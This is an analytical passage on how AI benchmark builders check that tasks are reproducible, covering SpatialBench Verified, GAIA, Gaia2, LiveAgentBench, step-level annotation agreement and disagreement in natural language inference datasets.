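One task that LatchBio discusses involves microglia, which are the brain's immune cells, and oligodendrocytes, which make the insulation around nerve fibres. The solver has to split a mixed list of genes into one group that indicates microglial activation and another that indicates inflammation in oligodendrocytes, then score the cells. Next, the solver finds the oligodendrocytes within an "appropriate radius" of each microglial cell in one region of the brain, calculates how strongly the two scores correlate at 4 and 90 weeks of age, and picks an interpretation of the result.

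| | Reference answer | Expert's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation at 4 weeks | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Correlation at 90 weeks | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Interpretation | Option 2 | Option 2 |

The expert noted that nobody could recover the exact numbers from the task as written. LatchBio agrees, and lists the choices that the prompt leaves open:

- how to split the gene list
- whether an inflammatory gene can belong to both groups
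- how to adjust the RNA counts, which are low and cover only selected genes
- what radius counts as neighbouring
- whether to pool the tissue sections or analyse each one separately

LatchBio also questions whether the supplied part of the dataset is large enough to give a reliable correlation at 4 weeks.

Suppose an expert has an independent 80% chance of making the same choice as the task's author at each of these five points. The chance of matching on all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance of passing would be somewhat higher, since some differences hardly change the result. But even small differences can change it a lot. LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* describes a different task, in which Claude Opus 4.7 counted follicles in ovary tissue. Its counts ranged from 50 to 456 because of small changes in the radius it used to group neighbouring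 points.

LatchBio stresses that the microglia expert agreed with the intended interpretation that activated microglia and inflamed oligodendrocytes become linked with age. But the expert found a weaker correlation at 90 weeks than at 4, which suggests the opposite. The expert may have distrusted the 4-week figure or chosen the option that best fits what biologists already know about ageing. This agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two analyses support the same conclusion.

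Bio.xyz's employees complained of unstated choices in BixBench. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of another AI agent, makes the same complaint, arguing that reference answers can depend on steps that appear only in the original analyst's notebook. The microglia task provides better evidence because a person tried it and recorded where the instructions were incomplete.

### The bone-marker task

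LatchBio's other example uses data from Visium, a technology that measures RNA in small spots across a slice of tissue. The solver selects the quarter of spots with the highest counts of COL1A1, a collagen gene, treating them as the richest in bone, and calculates the correlation between two other genes, COL1A2 and SPARC, in those spots. The solver should conclude that the two genes are strongly active together, as expected where cells are producing bone.

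| | Reference answer | Expert's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bone-rich spots | 762 | 735 |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Interpretation | Option 1 | Option 1 |

The expert reached the intended conclusion but failed the task. According to the expert's notes, the correlation depends heavily on normalisation, the way an analyst adjusts for some spots yielding more RNA than others. Without it, a spot that yields twice as much RNA tends to have twice the count for every gene, which makes genes look more correlated than they are. Analysts commonly correct for this by dividing each count by the spot's total. But if a few very active genes make up much of the total, this can make those genes look less correlated than they are.

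The number of spots also differs. A quarter of the spots came to 762 in the reference analysis and 735 in the expert's, so the two analyses probably started with about 3,050 and 2,940 spots, or treated ties differently.

LatchBio describes the problem as too narrow a tolerance. By the definition used for the permit count, the task is also underspecified, because the choice of normalisation changes the graded result. Unlike the microglia task, this one could be fixed with a better grader. The conclusion is the same at 0.62 and 0.85, so the grader could accept any correlation above, say, 0.5. The builder would first have to check that common mistakes don't also produce values above 0.5, which could happen if uneven RNA yields inflate every correlation.

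No sensible tolerance would fix the microglia task. A grader centred on −0.17 would need a tolerance of ±0.46 to accept the expert's 0.29 at 4 weeks. It would then accept anything from −0.63 to 0.29, which includes a strong negative correlation and a modest positive one. The builder has to specify the missing choices in the prompt or ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on them.

It can be hard to tell an open choice from a mistake. In another SpatialBench task, the solver calculates the correlation between Mbp and Plp1, two genes involved in making myelin. The reference answer is about 0.31. GPT-5.5 and two Claude models got about −0.16 because they normalised the data by dividing by each cell's total count, a standard step for other kinds of data. LatchBio treats this as the models' error, mainly on biological grounds. The two genes should be active together, and a handful of myelin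 genes dominate the totals in this dataset, so dividing by those totals creates a spurious negative correlation. That is a good reason to reject the models' answer, but the case would be stronger if several experts had separately avoided the same step, since LatchBio lists normalisation as an open choice in the microglia task.

Conventional cut-offs cause similar trouble. In the original benchmark, no model in the standard setup passed more than 22% of the quality-control tasks, and Workman and colleagues partly attributed this to models using thresholds suited to other technologies. Workman later called many of the field's numerical thresholds arbitrary. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the graders' cut-offs as well as the models' judgement.

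### How many tasks can experts reproduce?

The two rounds allow a rough estimate of how many failures were due to the experts. Call a task *reproducible* if a competent expert can reach the reference answer from the prompt and data. Let *w* be the share of tasks that are reproducible and *p* the chance that an attempt at a reproducible task succeeds. Assume that attempts at other tasks always fail.

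An expert had already passed each of the ten controls, so they were all reproducible under this assumption. Eight passed again, which gives *p* = 0.8. In round one, the share of tasks that passed should equal *w* × *p*, so

w = (94 / 159) / 0.8 ≈ 0.74

This amounts to about 118 reproducible tasks. The experts passed 94 of them in round one, which leaves about 24 among the 65 failures. With an 80% success rate, about 19 of those should pass in round two, and the actual number was 21.

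The close match is encouraging because other values of *p* would have fitted badly. The model predicts 94 × (1 − *p*) passes among the earlier failures, which is about 38 if *p* is 0.6 and about 5 if *p* is 0.95.

But eight successes in only ten controls are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The model also uses the same *p* for both rounds, although the first was rushed and the second gave experts far more time per task. If *p* is instead the success rate in round two alone, that assumption isn't needed, and the number of reproducible tasks is 94 + 21 / *p*.

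| Success rate in round two | Reproducible tasks | Reproducible tasks among the 44 dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 116 | 1 |
| 80% | 120 | 5 |
| 49% | 137 | 22 |

The number of false rejections is probably higher than five. The controls were tasks that a hurried expert had already solved, so they were probably easier than the reproducible tasks among the failures. If experts had only a 50% chance of solving those harder tasks, about 21 of the 44 dropped tasks were reproducible.

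### Keeping a task after one success

LatchBio wanted evidence that an independent expert could reproduce each reference answer, and one success provides it. Requiring only one success suits this check because many failures came from haste. If LatchBio had required two, it would have discarded sound tasks whenever either expert made a mistake.

However, one success doesn't show that experts converge on the answer. Suppose a task has two defensible methods, half of all experts use each, and the grader accepts only one. The task has no stable solution procedure, but at least one of two experts has a 75% chance of passing it. Experts can also pass by guessing. About 30% of the original tasks were multiple-choice, and if such a question has four options, two people who guess have a 44% chance of at least one success.

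The rule becomes more lenient as more experts try. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, another benchmark of biological data analysis, counts a task as solvable by humans if at least one of up to five experts got it right. If experts were equally likely to use either of two methods, and only one gave the accepted answer, at least one of five experts would succeed 97% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, 76 tasks count as solvable. Anthropic keeps the 23 that no expert solved as a separate group and acknowledges that they may be impossible or just very hard. Separate scores for the two groups let readers decide how much weight to give the doubtful tasks.

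The controls provide the only direct evidence of convergence in SpatialBench Verified. If their 80% success rate holds for all 94 tasks that passed in round one, a second expert would also have passed about 75 of them. The evidence is weaker for the 21 tasks added in round two, which the first expert failed and the second passed. The first expert was probably short of time on some of these, and on others the two experts may have made different defensible choices.

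LatchBio compared each expert's answer with the reference answer, but doesn't report comparing the experts' answers with each other. It could still do so with the answers it already has. If two experts gave the same answer to one of the 44 dropped tasks, LatchBio might be able to correct the reference answer and keep the task. If their answers differed, LatchBio could use their code to find where the analyses diverged.

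### An 11.6-point rise

On average, models scored 11.6 percentage points higher on the 115 verified tasks than on all 159, and their ranking stayed the same. They must therefore have averaged about 30 points lower on the 44 dropped tasks than on the full benchmark (11.6 × 115 / 44).

GPT-5.5, for example, scored 57.6% on the full set. If its score rose by the average amount, it got about 69% on the verified tasks and 27% on the dropped ones. It could have passed those 27% by sound analysis, by guessing or by making the same choices as the task's author. Some of the dropped tasks may have been sound ones that two experts happened to fail.

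Dropping such tasks would also raise scores, because tasks that are hard for experts are often hard for models. Suppose five of the dropped tasks were reproducible, and models did as badly on them as on the other 39. Putting them back would reduce the rise from 11.6 points to about 10, or to about 5 if 22 were reproducible. So faulty tasks probably account for much of the rise, but making the benchmark easier could account for anywhere from a little to more than half of it.

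The unchanged order is weak evidence about whether the dropped tasks were faulty. If every model does badly on a group of tasks, removing the group raises all the scores together. The corrections to BIRD had a different effect because they turned failures into passes for particular systems.

Later scores suggest that most of the verified tasks are sound. AnotherWrapper's *SpatialBench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at 77.6% on 1 September 2026, so, lucky guesses aside, a solver can reach at least three-quarters of the reference answers. In December 2026 LatchBio released BioBench-Hard, a set of 80 of the most difficult tasks from its benchmarks, and described the tasks as newly improved. Tasks chosen for difficulty tend to include a higher share of faulty ones, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, so the quality of those improvements matters more than it would for a random selection.

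### Changing the assumptions in a reference solution

A builder can look for hidden choices before paying any experts by replacing one assumption in the reference solution with another that a competent person could defend, then running the grader on the new result. If the new result fails, the grade depends on that assumption, and the builder should check whether the prompt or data settles it. For the microglia task, the builder would have tried a few different radii and ways of normalising the counts.

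*Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* (Wu, July 2026) describes an AI agent doing this to a benchmark task on photosynthesis in leaves. A reviewer had asked whether agents were failing the task for the right reasons. Wu's agent first found that the instructions wrongly said several cases used the same row of input data, when they used five different rows. It then changed assumptions in the reference solution, such as the formula for electron transport and a constant that describes how an enzyme responds to carbon dioxide. Some alternatives were scientifically defensible but failed the grader by a wide margin.

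The agent concluded that solving the task meant guessing the author's preferences. Wu objected that choosing the right equations and constants is part of the science, and that listing them all would reduce the task to a coding exercise. The agent then reread the task and recognised that the reference solution used a well-known family of leaf models, so the solution's assumptions were less arbitrary than they had seemed.

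They decided to name the model family in the prompt without giving its equations or constants. The prompt would also make clear whether the light measurements were already in the form the model needs. An expert would still have to find and implement the right model, but would no longer have to guess which one the author intended.

This is a sensible fix, though the essay doesn't report how agents or experts did on the revised task. Naming a family may also not be enough. If published versions of the model use different constants, two experts could each pick a respectable one and get different results. Rerunning the same test with each version's constants would show whether this matters.

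OpenAI built a more systematic form of the test into GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of 129 problems in genetics and related fields. Li and Ho (2026) describe two requirements. Reasonable differences in analysis, such as slightly different quality cut-offs, must lead to the same grade, while plausible but wrong analyses must fail by a clear margin. The second requirement keeps the builders from settling every dispute by accepting a wider range of answers. Because the data are simulated, the builders know how each dataset was generated and can adjust it until both requirements hold.

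Outside experts still found choices the builders had missed. In a problem about ancestry, a reviewer pointed out that a solver could reasonably weight uncertain results by their probability instead of treating each one as definite. OpenAI changed the grader to accept both methods. The prompt for a problem about a cancer gene didn't make clear that only activation caused by a large rearrangement of DNA should count, so OpenAI added this.

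These experts reviewed the problems with the full design in front of them and didn't have to solve them independently. They estimated that a typical problem would take a specialist 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). Changing assumptions takes much less work, but it covers only the alternatives that someone thinks to try. An expert who starts from the data may use a method that the builder didn't consider, and LatchBio found that some of SpatialBench's tolerances had rejected valid methods for this reason.

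## GAIA and later agent benchmarks: agreeing on answers and agreeing on steps

SpatialBench's experts submitted their code along with their answers, but whether a task stayed in the benchmark depended only on the answers. AI agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Some builders of agent benchmarks check only that people reach the same answer, and others also have annotators check the steps.

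### Two new annotators for every GAIA question

Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released GAIA, a set of 466 questions for general-purpose AI assistants, in November 2023. The questions rarely need expert knowledge, but they take patience. One shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, using the standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The answer is +4.6%. Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, and a response must match it almost exactly to be marked correct.

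The ice cream question includes a date because, as Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) point out in *GAIA*, a question that relies on a web page is ambiguous if the page has changed and the question doesn't specify a version. The person who wrote the question seldom notices this, so the team had two new annotators independently answer each of 623 new questions.

| Outcome | Share of questions | Approximate number |
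| --- | --- | --- |
| Both new annotators matched the writer's answer | 55% | 343 |
| One matched | 27% | 168 |
| Neither matched | 18% | 112 |

A GAIA question counted as valid if both annotators' answers matched the writer's, or if one matched and the other annotator had made a mistake. GPQA Diamond uses nearly the same rule. By this standard, 68% of GAIA's questions, about 424, were valid as written. About 81 of the valid questions had only one match, so the builders blamed roughly half of all single mismatches on the annotator and half on the question.

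The share of valid questions fell from 75% at the easiest of three levels to 47% at the hardest. Harder questions take more steps, and the wording can be ambiguous at each one.

Mialon and colleagues write that most questions with a disagreement needed only a simple fix, and that they removed the rest. Judging by the totals, removal was probably more common. If all 466 final questions came from the 623, and they kept every valid one, they repaired only about 42 of the 199 questions that failed the check. They may have repaired more if they dropped some valid questions for other reasons.

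The table also contains some evidence that the questions themselves, not just careless annotators, caused many of the mismatches. Across all attempts, the new annotators matched the writer 68.5% of the time. If every attempt had been equally likely to match, both annotators would have matched on 47% of questions, one on 43% and neither on 10%. The actual shares for both and neither were higher. Some questions were therefore much more likely than others to produce a mismatch, because they were unclear or hard, or because the writer's answer was wrong.

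The same figures give a rough idea of how many faulty questions got through. On about 14% of the 623 questions, one annotator matched but the builders blamed the question for the other's mismatch. On another 18%, neither matched. Suppose all of these questions were faulty, and that each annotator had an independent chance *m* of matching the writer on a faulty question. Then

2m(1 − m) / (1 − m)² = 14 / 18

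which gives *m* ≈ 0.28. Both annotators would match on about 8% of the faulty questions, and those questions would pass as valid. That comes to about 17 questions, or 4% of the valid ones. The number would be higher if people tend to read an unclear question the same way.

On GAIA's discussion page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, users have disputed the answers to at least three of the 166 questions in the dataset's public part. These complaints don't amount to an audit, and someone whose agent has just failed a question has a reason to blame the answer.

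GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the same validation. It counts only attempts on valid questions, so it excludes every mismatch that the builders attributed to a faulty question. The equivalent figure for all 623 questions is 68.5%. Using one figure or the other makes little difference to the paper's main comparison, since GPT-4 with plugins scored only 15%, but it would matter for a model that scored 80%, between the two figures.

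### One answer and many routes

GAIA's question writers recorded how they found their answers. One question asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The writer listed eight steps, from searching for "nih" on Google to reading the number, 90, from a table on the trial's page. The record for a new annotator contains only the answer, whether it matched the writer's, and the cause of any mismatch. An annotator who typed the trial's topic straight into a search engine and found 90 would therefore count as agreeing with the writer, despite taking different steps.

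Mialon and colleagues intended this, noting that different paths can lead to the correct answer and that there is no simple way to grade them. They also found that models used paths the annotators had not. GPT-4 without web access answered some questions for which people had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorized the facts. Models without tools to open files or images solved some questions that people had answered by opening them.

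This freedom does little harm if a wrong route is unlikely to lead to the right answer. One of GAIA's hardest questions starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver must identify the one who looks smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes they spent there. The answer is "White; 5876". Picking the wrong astronaut or the wrong group would almost certainly produce a different name and number. But GPQA questions have only four options, so two people can easily make different mistakes and choose the same letter.

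The astronaut question also shows how much a writer has to specify. It sets a cut-off date of August 2023, because astronauts may fly again, and excludes members of the group who never went to space. Without that exclusion, one person might name an astronaut who spent zero minutes in space while another ignored such cases. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that this much detail makes some questions sound unnatural. They estimate that writing, checking and repairing a question takes two hours of annotators' time.

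If someone edits or deletes the web page that a question depends on, two new annotators may no longer find the answer on which the original two agreed, even if the question is well specified. GAIA's builders chose sources they expected to last and specified dates where necessary, but they still expected questions to break over time and suggested replacing the broken ones every year.

### Carrying out someone else's steps

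*LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose annotators check the steps for solving each task as well as the answer. The benchmark, from researchers at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, has 374 tasks, mostly in Chinese, based on questions people had posted online. The annotator who writes a task also writes down the steps for solving it. Other annotators then carry out every step to confirm that the steps lead to the answer.

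Carrying out the written steps can reveal a missing step, a dead link or an answer that the steps don't produce. When the steps work, it shows that at least one route leads to the answer. It doesn't show that a competent person would choose that route, because someone who follows written steps makes few choices of their own. If the steps for the permit task included "filter on the calendar-year column", everyone who followed them would count 1,204 permits without needing to think about the fiscal year.

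In a separate check, LiveAgentBench has two people independently answer each task without reference material. If their answers differ, a third person checks whether the task is ambiguous and gives the final answer. An ambiguous question can therefore stay in the benchmark if nobody rewrites it, as in BIRD.

The builders don't report how often the two people agreed. They report that humans completed 69.25% of the tasks, but not how they measured this. If the two blind respondents did about as well, and their errors were independent, both would have reached the reference answer on about 48% of tasks. The third person would then have had to settle the answers to up to about half of the tasks. It would therefore help to know how many of the final answers a new respondent could reproduce.

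### Fixing only the actions that change something

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to GAIA, grades some of the agent's steps. It places the agent in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat and a calendar. People wrote 800 scenarios for it, and the builders added 320 variants with extra difficulties such as random tool failures.

Gaia2 distinguishes between read actions, which only retrieve information, and write actions, which change something. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and then send it to the father. The agent can search the messages in any order and any number of times, but it must send the right request to the mother and the right password to the father.

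An annotator sets out the required write actions as a graph, with arrows showing which must happen first. If two actions both depend on a third but not on each other, the agent can do them in either order. The grader requires details such as the recipient to match exactly and uses a language model to judge whether the text of a message is equivalent. Some actions must also happen within a set time.

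This is a sensible compromise because it ignores most differences in how people look things up but still detects when an agent reaches the right final state through bad steps. For example, an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it fails because it has taken more write actions than the graph allows.

The drawback is that the graph has to contain the only acceptable set of changes. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume there are no equivalent write actions when grading. If the annotator's graph uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through the Messages app, the agent fails. Two competent people could easily choose different apps unless the request named one.

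Independent annotators validate each scenario in several rounds. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Gaia2 and the software behind it, says the scenario's creator can write a step-by-step explanation to help reviewers check it. This makes errors in the graph easier to find, but it also shows reviewers the creator's route before they have thought of their own, as the reference fix did for SWE-bench reviewers. A stronger test would be to give another person only the user's request and the simulated phone, and compare their write actions with the graph.

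Froger and colleagues tested the grader on 450 attempts that people had labelled by hand, and it agreed with 98% of the labels. A language model judging the attempts on its own agreed with 72%. This is good evidence that the grader applies the graphs correctly, but the comparison did not test whether two annotators would draw the same graph from the same request.

One group of scenarios is ambiguous on purpose. In these, the agent should do whatever is clear and then tell the user about the problem. For example, a user might ask the agent to schedule an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days when one of those slots is already taken. Some human assistants would book over the existing event and others would ask first, and both could defend their choice. The builders therefore require the request to include an instruction, such as "Ask me in case there are conflicts", that settles how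 the agent should handle the conflict.

Other benchmarks allow more than one sequence of steps. *MCP-AgentBench*, which tests how agents use outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, does not prescribe a sequence because several can be valid. *GeoBenchX*, a benchmark of geographic data tasks, stores several reference solutions instead.

A grader that stores several solutions will still reject valid ones that the builder left off the list. If 60% of competent people would solve a task one way, 30% another and 10% a third, a grader with only the first two solutions would reject one competent person in ten. Having people solve the task independently is a good way to find the missing solution, because the builder can add any valid solution that the list would have rejected.

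But the builder also has to check that the methods give equivalent results. Two ways of calculating the same distance belong on the list. If one method measures distance by road and the other in a straight line, the question is underspecified, and accepting both answers only hides the problem.

### Agreeing on where a procedure fails

To measure agreement on steps, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same judgement, and that choice can greatly change the result.

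In *How2Everything*, a benchmark of how-to instructions, annotators agreed more on whether there was a failure than on where the first one occurred. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.273 in a pilot. After refinement, it rose to 0.593 for the yes/no judgement about failure. It was only 0.307 for the location of the first failure.

A hypothetical example shows how both later figures can be true. Suppose two annotators each read 100 sets of ten-step instructions. They agree that 40 sets have no serious failure and that another 40 have one. They disagree about the remaining 20, with each annotator seeing a serious failure in 10 of them. Raw agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.60, and alpha is almost the same.

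Now the annotators have to name the first step that fails. If they choose the same step in only 10 of the 40 sets that both consider faulty, they agree on 50 sets in total. If the failures they report are spread evenly over the ten steps, chance agreement is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275. Kappa is then

(0.50 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275) ≈ 0.31

Chance agreement is lower than before, so the correction for chance doesn't explain the lower figure. The annotators often agree that something is wrong with the instructions but identify different problems. A builder who collected only yes/no judgements would miss this disagreement.

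The figure may be low partly because two annotators who notice the same fault but assign it to different steps are counted as disagreeing completely. For example, one might blame step 4 for leaving out the oven temperature, and the other might blame step 5, where the cook needs it. Reading their explanations would separate such cases from real differences of opinion.

Showing annotators suggested labels can also raise agreement. *AgentProcessBench* reports 89.1% agreement among people judging the individual steps of an agent's work, but these annotators could see reference annotations written by language models, so their judgements were not independent. Suppose each step gets one of two labels, and each annotator independently changes the model's label on a random 6% of steps. Two annotators would then agree on about 89% of steps, regardless of whether the model's labels were correct.

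Real annotators presumably change suggestions for better reasons than that. A fairer test would have some of them label a sample of steps without the suggestions and compare agreement rates with and without them. A large drop without the suggestions would mean much of the 89.1% agreement came from annotators starting with the same labels.

### Two runs of one model

*Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, September 2026) examines step-level agreement in more detail. Using records of AI agents handling retail customer service, it aims to describe the purpose of what an agent did instead of just listing the tools it called.

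A customer might ask to change an order to another colour. The agent looks up the order and replies, "Blue is available. Would you like me to make that change?" Looking up the order is one action, and the reply contains two more because it presents the available options and asks for the customer's decision. An annotator labels each action from a list of 24 and records the message or tool call where it began, along with any other events that show its purpose, such as the customer's request.

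To test the list, two separate runs of a language model annotated the same 32 conversations. The first run recorded 499 actions and the second 491. An action counted as a match if both runs gave it the same label at the same starting point. The overlap between the runs is

A = 2a / (2a + p + q)

where *a* is the number of matches, *p* is the number of actions that only the first run recorded and *q* is the number that only the second recorded. Each match counts twice because it accounts for one record from each run. There were 486 matches, which left 13 unmatched actions in the first run and 5 in the second, so

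A = (2 × 486) / (2 × 486 + 13 + 5) = 972 / 990 ≈ 0.982

Li and colleagues then changed what had to match and calculated the overlap again from the same annotations.

| What had to match | Matches | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point, label and cited evidence | 395 | 0.798 |
| Starting point and one of 24 labels | 486 | 0.982 |
| Starting point only, with all labels merged into one | 488 | 0.986 |

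The bottom row, which uses a single label for all actions, has the highest overlap. One of its two extra matches comes from a message in which the agent explains the limits on changing a product. One run labelled this as ruling on whether the requested change was allowed, and the other as declining a request outside the agent's powers. This counts as a disagreement with 24 labels but as a match with one, even though the runs still differ on what the agent was doing.

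This isn't a quirk of the data. Suppose the first run uses label *k* at some starting point *x*ₖ times, and the second run uses it *y*ₖ times. The number of matches for that label is the smaller of the two counts. Merging the labels adds up the counts before comparing them, and

min(Σ xₖ, Σ yₖ) ≥ Σ min(xₖ, yₖ)

In the message about product changes, the counts for the two labels are 1 and 0 in the first run and 0 and 1 in the second. The left-hand side is min(1, 1) = 1, and the right-hand side is 0 + 0 = 0. Merging labels therefore never lowers the overlap if the recorded actions and their starting points stay the same. A builder who chose a list of labels by its agreement score alone would have no reason to stop merging until only one label was left.

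The top row needs to be read with some care because two runs can cite different evidence for the same action and both be right. In one message, the agent asks a customer to choose a replacement suitcase and a payment method. Both runs labelled this as a request for input, but one cited events 7 and 31 in the conversation and the other cited 31 and 35. The drop to 0.798 reflects many differences in what the runs relied on, which the 0.982 doesn't capture. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the annotations are wrong.

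Much of the agreement was also easy to get. In each run, 185 actions began with a tool call, and the runs agreed on all of them. Li and colleagues wrote a simple rule that uses only the tool names, and it reproduced all 185 and added one extra. More than a third of the actions could therefore be labelled without understanding the conversation. All the disagreements were about messages, where the overlap was 0.971.

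The more serious limitation is that both annotators were runs of the same model (Claude Opus 5, according to the study's records). The runs could not see each other's work, but they had the same training and probably the same tendencies. The software that prepared the conversations also cut off tool results after 110 characters, so both runs missed any important detail that came later. High overlap can't rule out this kind of shared error, which BIRD's annotators made when they relied on the same faulty notes.

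Li and colleagues say their figures measure repeatability, not accuracy. They propose that two people annotate complete conversations before seeing any of the model's output.

### Coarse labels and unstable procedures

The two runs agreed most often on one of the least informative labels, which covers any message in which the agent asks the customer for something it needs before making a change. Each run used this label 72 times, and all 72 matched. Yet both runs produced comments that the label combined different things, such as asking for a missing detail, offering a choice and getting final permission to go ahead.

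Those differences matter in customer service. An agent that asks which colour the customer wants and then changes the order has not necessarily asked for permission. Two annotators could agree that it "asked for input" and still disagree about whether the customer had authorised the change. Li and colleagues suggest splitting the label into four but have not yet tested this. The split would probably lower agreement, but it might make the annotations more useful.

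The permit task shows the same effect on a smaller scale. One analyst filtered on the calendar year and the other on the fiscal year. Suppose the first worked in a spreadsheet and the second in Python, and someone describes their work at three levels of detail.

| Description of each analyst's four steps | Matching steps | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the table, pick a year column, filter, count | 4 | 1.00 |
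| The same, but naming the column | 3 | 0.75 |
| The same, but also naming the software used for each step | 0 | 0.00 |

Every row describes the same work by the analysts, whose counts differed by 37 permits. The first description leaves out the choice that caused the difference. The last one includes a difference that doesn't affect the count, so it would also show no overlap between two analysts who had both used the calendar year and reached 1,204.

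Comparing only final answers is also coarse, because it treats all procedures that reach the same answer as equivalent. This includes procedures that would give different answers on another dataset, such as BIRD's correct and faulty queries for the slowest lap.

The useful level of detail gives a separate label to each choice that can change the result. Wu's agent looked for such choices by changing assumptions in a reference solution. The differences between two experts' records give a builder a list of assumptions to change, including some the builder might not have thought to try.

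## Natural language inference: disagreement that more annotators do not remove

The benchmark builders above mostly treated disagreement as a fault to repair, whether in the wording, the reference answer or an annotator's work. Research on natural language inference (NLI) has found disagreement that persists however many people answer. An NLI item takes seconds to answer, so researchers can ask 100 people the same one, which few could do with a database query or a tissue analysis.

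In NLI, the solver reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives these examples of the three usual labels.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | Entailment (it follows) |
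| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | Contradiction (it can't be true) |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | Neutral (it may or may not be true) |

### Dropping disputed pairs or taking a vote

PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge in 2005, with only two labels, true and false. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the person who created each pair labelled it, and a second judge then labelled it from the two texts alone. The two agreed on about 80% of pairs, a kappa of 0.6, and the organisers dropped the rest. One organiser then removed about another 13% that seemed controversial. Together, these steps removed a third of the pairs and left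 1,367.

That extra review probably helped. If people flip a coin on hard pairs, as in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model, then besides the 20% of pairs that mismatched, about another 20% were just as hard but matched by chance. If the 13% that the organiser removed all came from this second group, 7 of every 67 remaining pairs were hard, and a new judge would disagree with about 5% of the labels. If the organiser had removed pairs at random, a new judge would disagree with about 12%. One participating team relabelled the whole test set and disagreed with 5% of the labels. Two others relabelled smaller samples and disagreed with 4% and 9%.

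The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, has 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers read a photo's caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, four more workers each chose a label. The rule for setting the reference answer was much more lenient, requiring only that at least three of the five people had chosen the same label.

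| | 2005 challenge | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels per checked pair | 2 | 5 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 20% | 41.7% |
| Pairs left out | 33%, including the extra review | 2.0% |

For almost 40% of SNLI's checked pairs, one or two of the five annotators gave a different answer from the reference. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that some of this disagreement probably reflected real uncertainty about what follows from a sentence.

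### A precise definition or ordinary readers

The 2005 organisers defined entailment as what people would typically infer, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. Very probable inferences counted as true. One text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. PASCAL labels this true, although the cardinal could in theory have died of his wounds a year later.

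Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued in 2005 that the task needed a more precise definition. They wanted it to limit how much knowledge of the world a reader may use, and to separate what a sentence strictly entails from what it suggests. "Some of the rods bent", for instance, suggests that others didn't, but it would still be true if they all had. Manning defended the informal definition in 2006. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) summarises the exchange.

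Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because language software has to handle the inferences people make in practice. He thought the right judges were readers who are "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", and not "semanticists or similar academics".

Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair that supports the case for precision. The premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the label is neutral if they may describe different boats. Like the permit task, the pair is underspecified, and a rule about whether to assume the same event would settle the label.

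But a general rule can produce labels that no ordinary reader would accept. If annotators must always assume that two sentences describe the same event, they must label a sentence about a judge's appointment as contradicting one about eating a sandwich. SNLI, which Manning helped build, uses a narrower rule that both sentences describe the same photo. This removes most of the doubt about which event or object a sentence refers to, while ordinary readers still judge the inference.

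Manning's approach gives each pair one correct label only if ordinary readers mostly infer the same things.

### Fifty ratings per pair

To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers, who used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was to be true. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

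Ratings should cluster around one value if disagreement is only noise, and around two if readers fall into two camps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. An extra curve that only captured noise would have made these predictions worse.

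One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. For about 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the models differed, the one with more curves usually predicted better. In one pair with a second curve, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful.

The 20% may include some pairs on which annotators did not split into two groups. Because a slider has ends, ratings can pile up near one end with a long tail, and two curves can fit that shape better than one. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had removed workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's, which probably reduced the disagreement they found.

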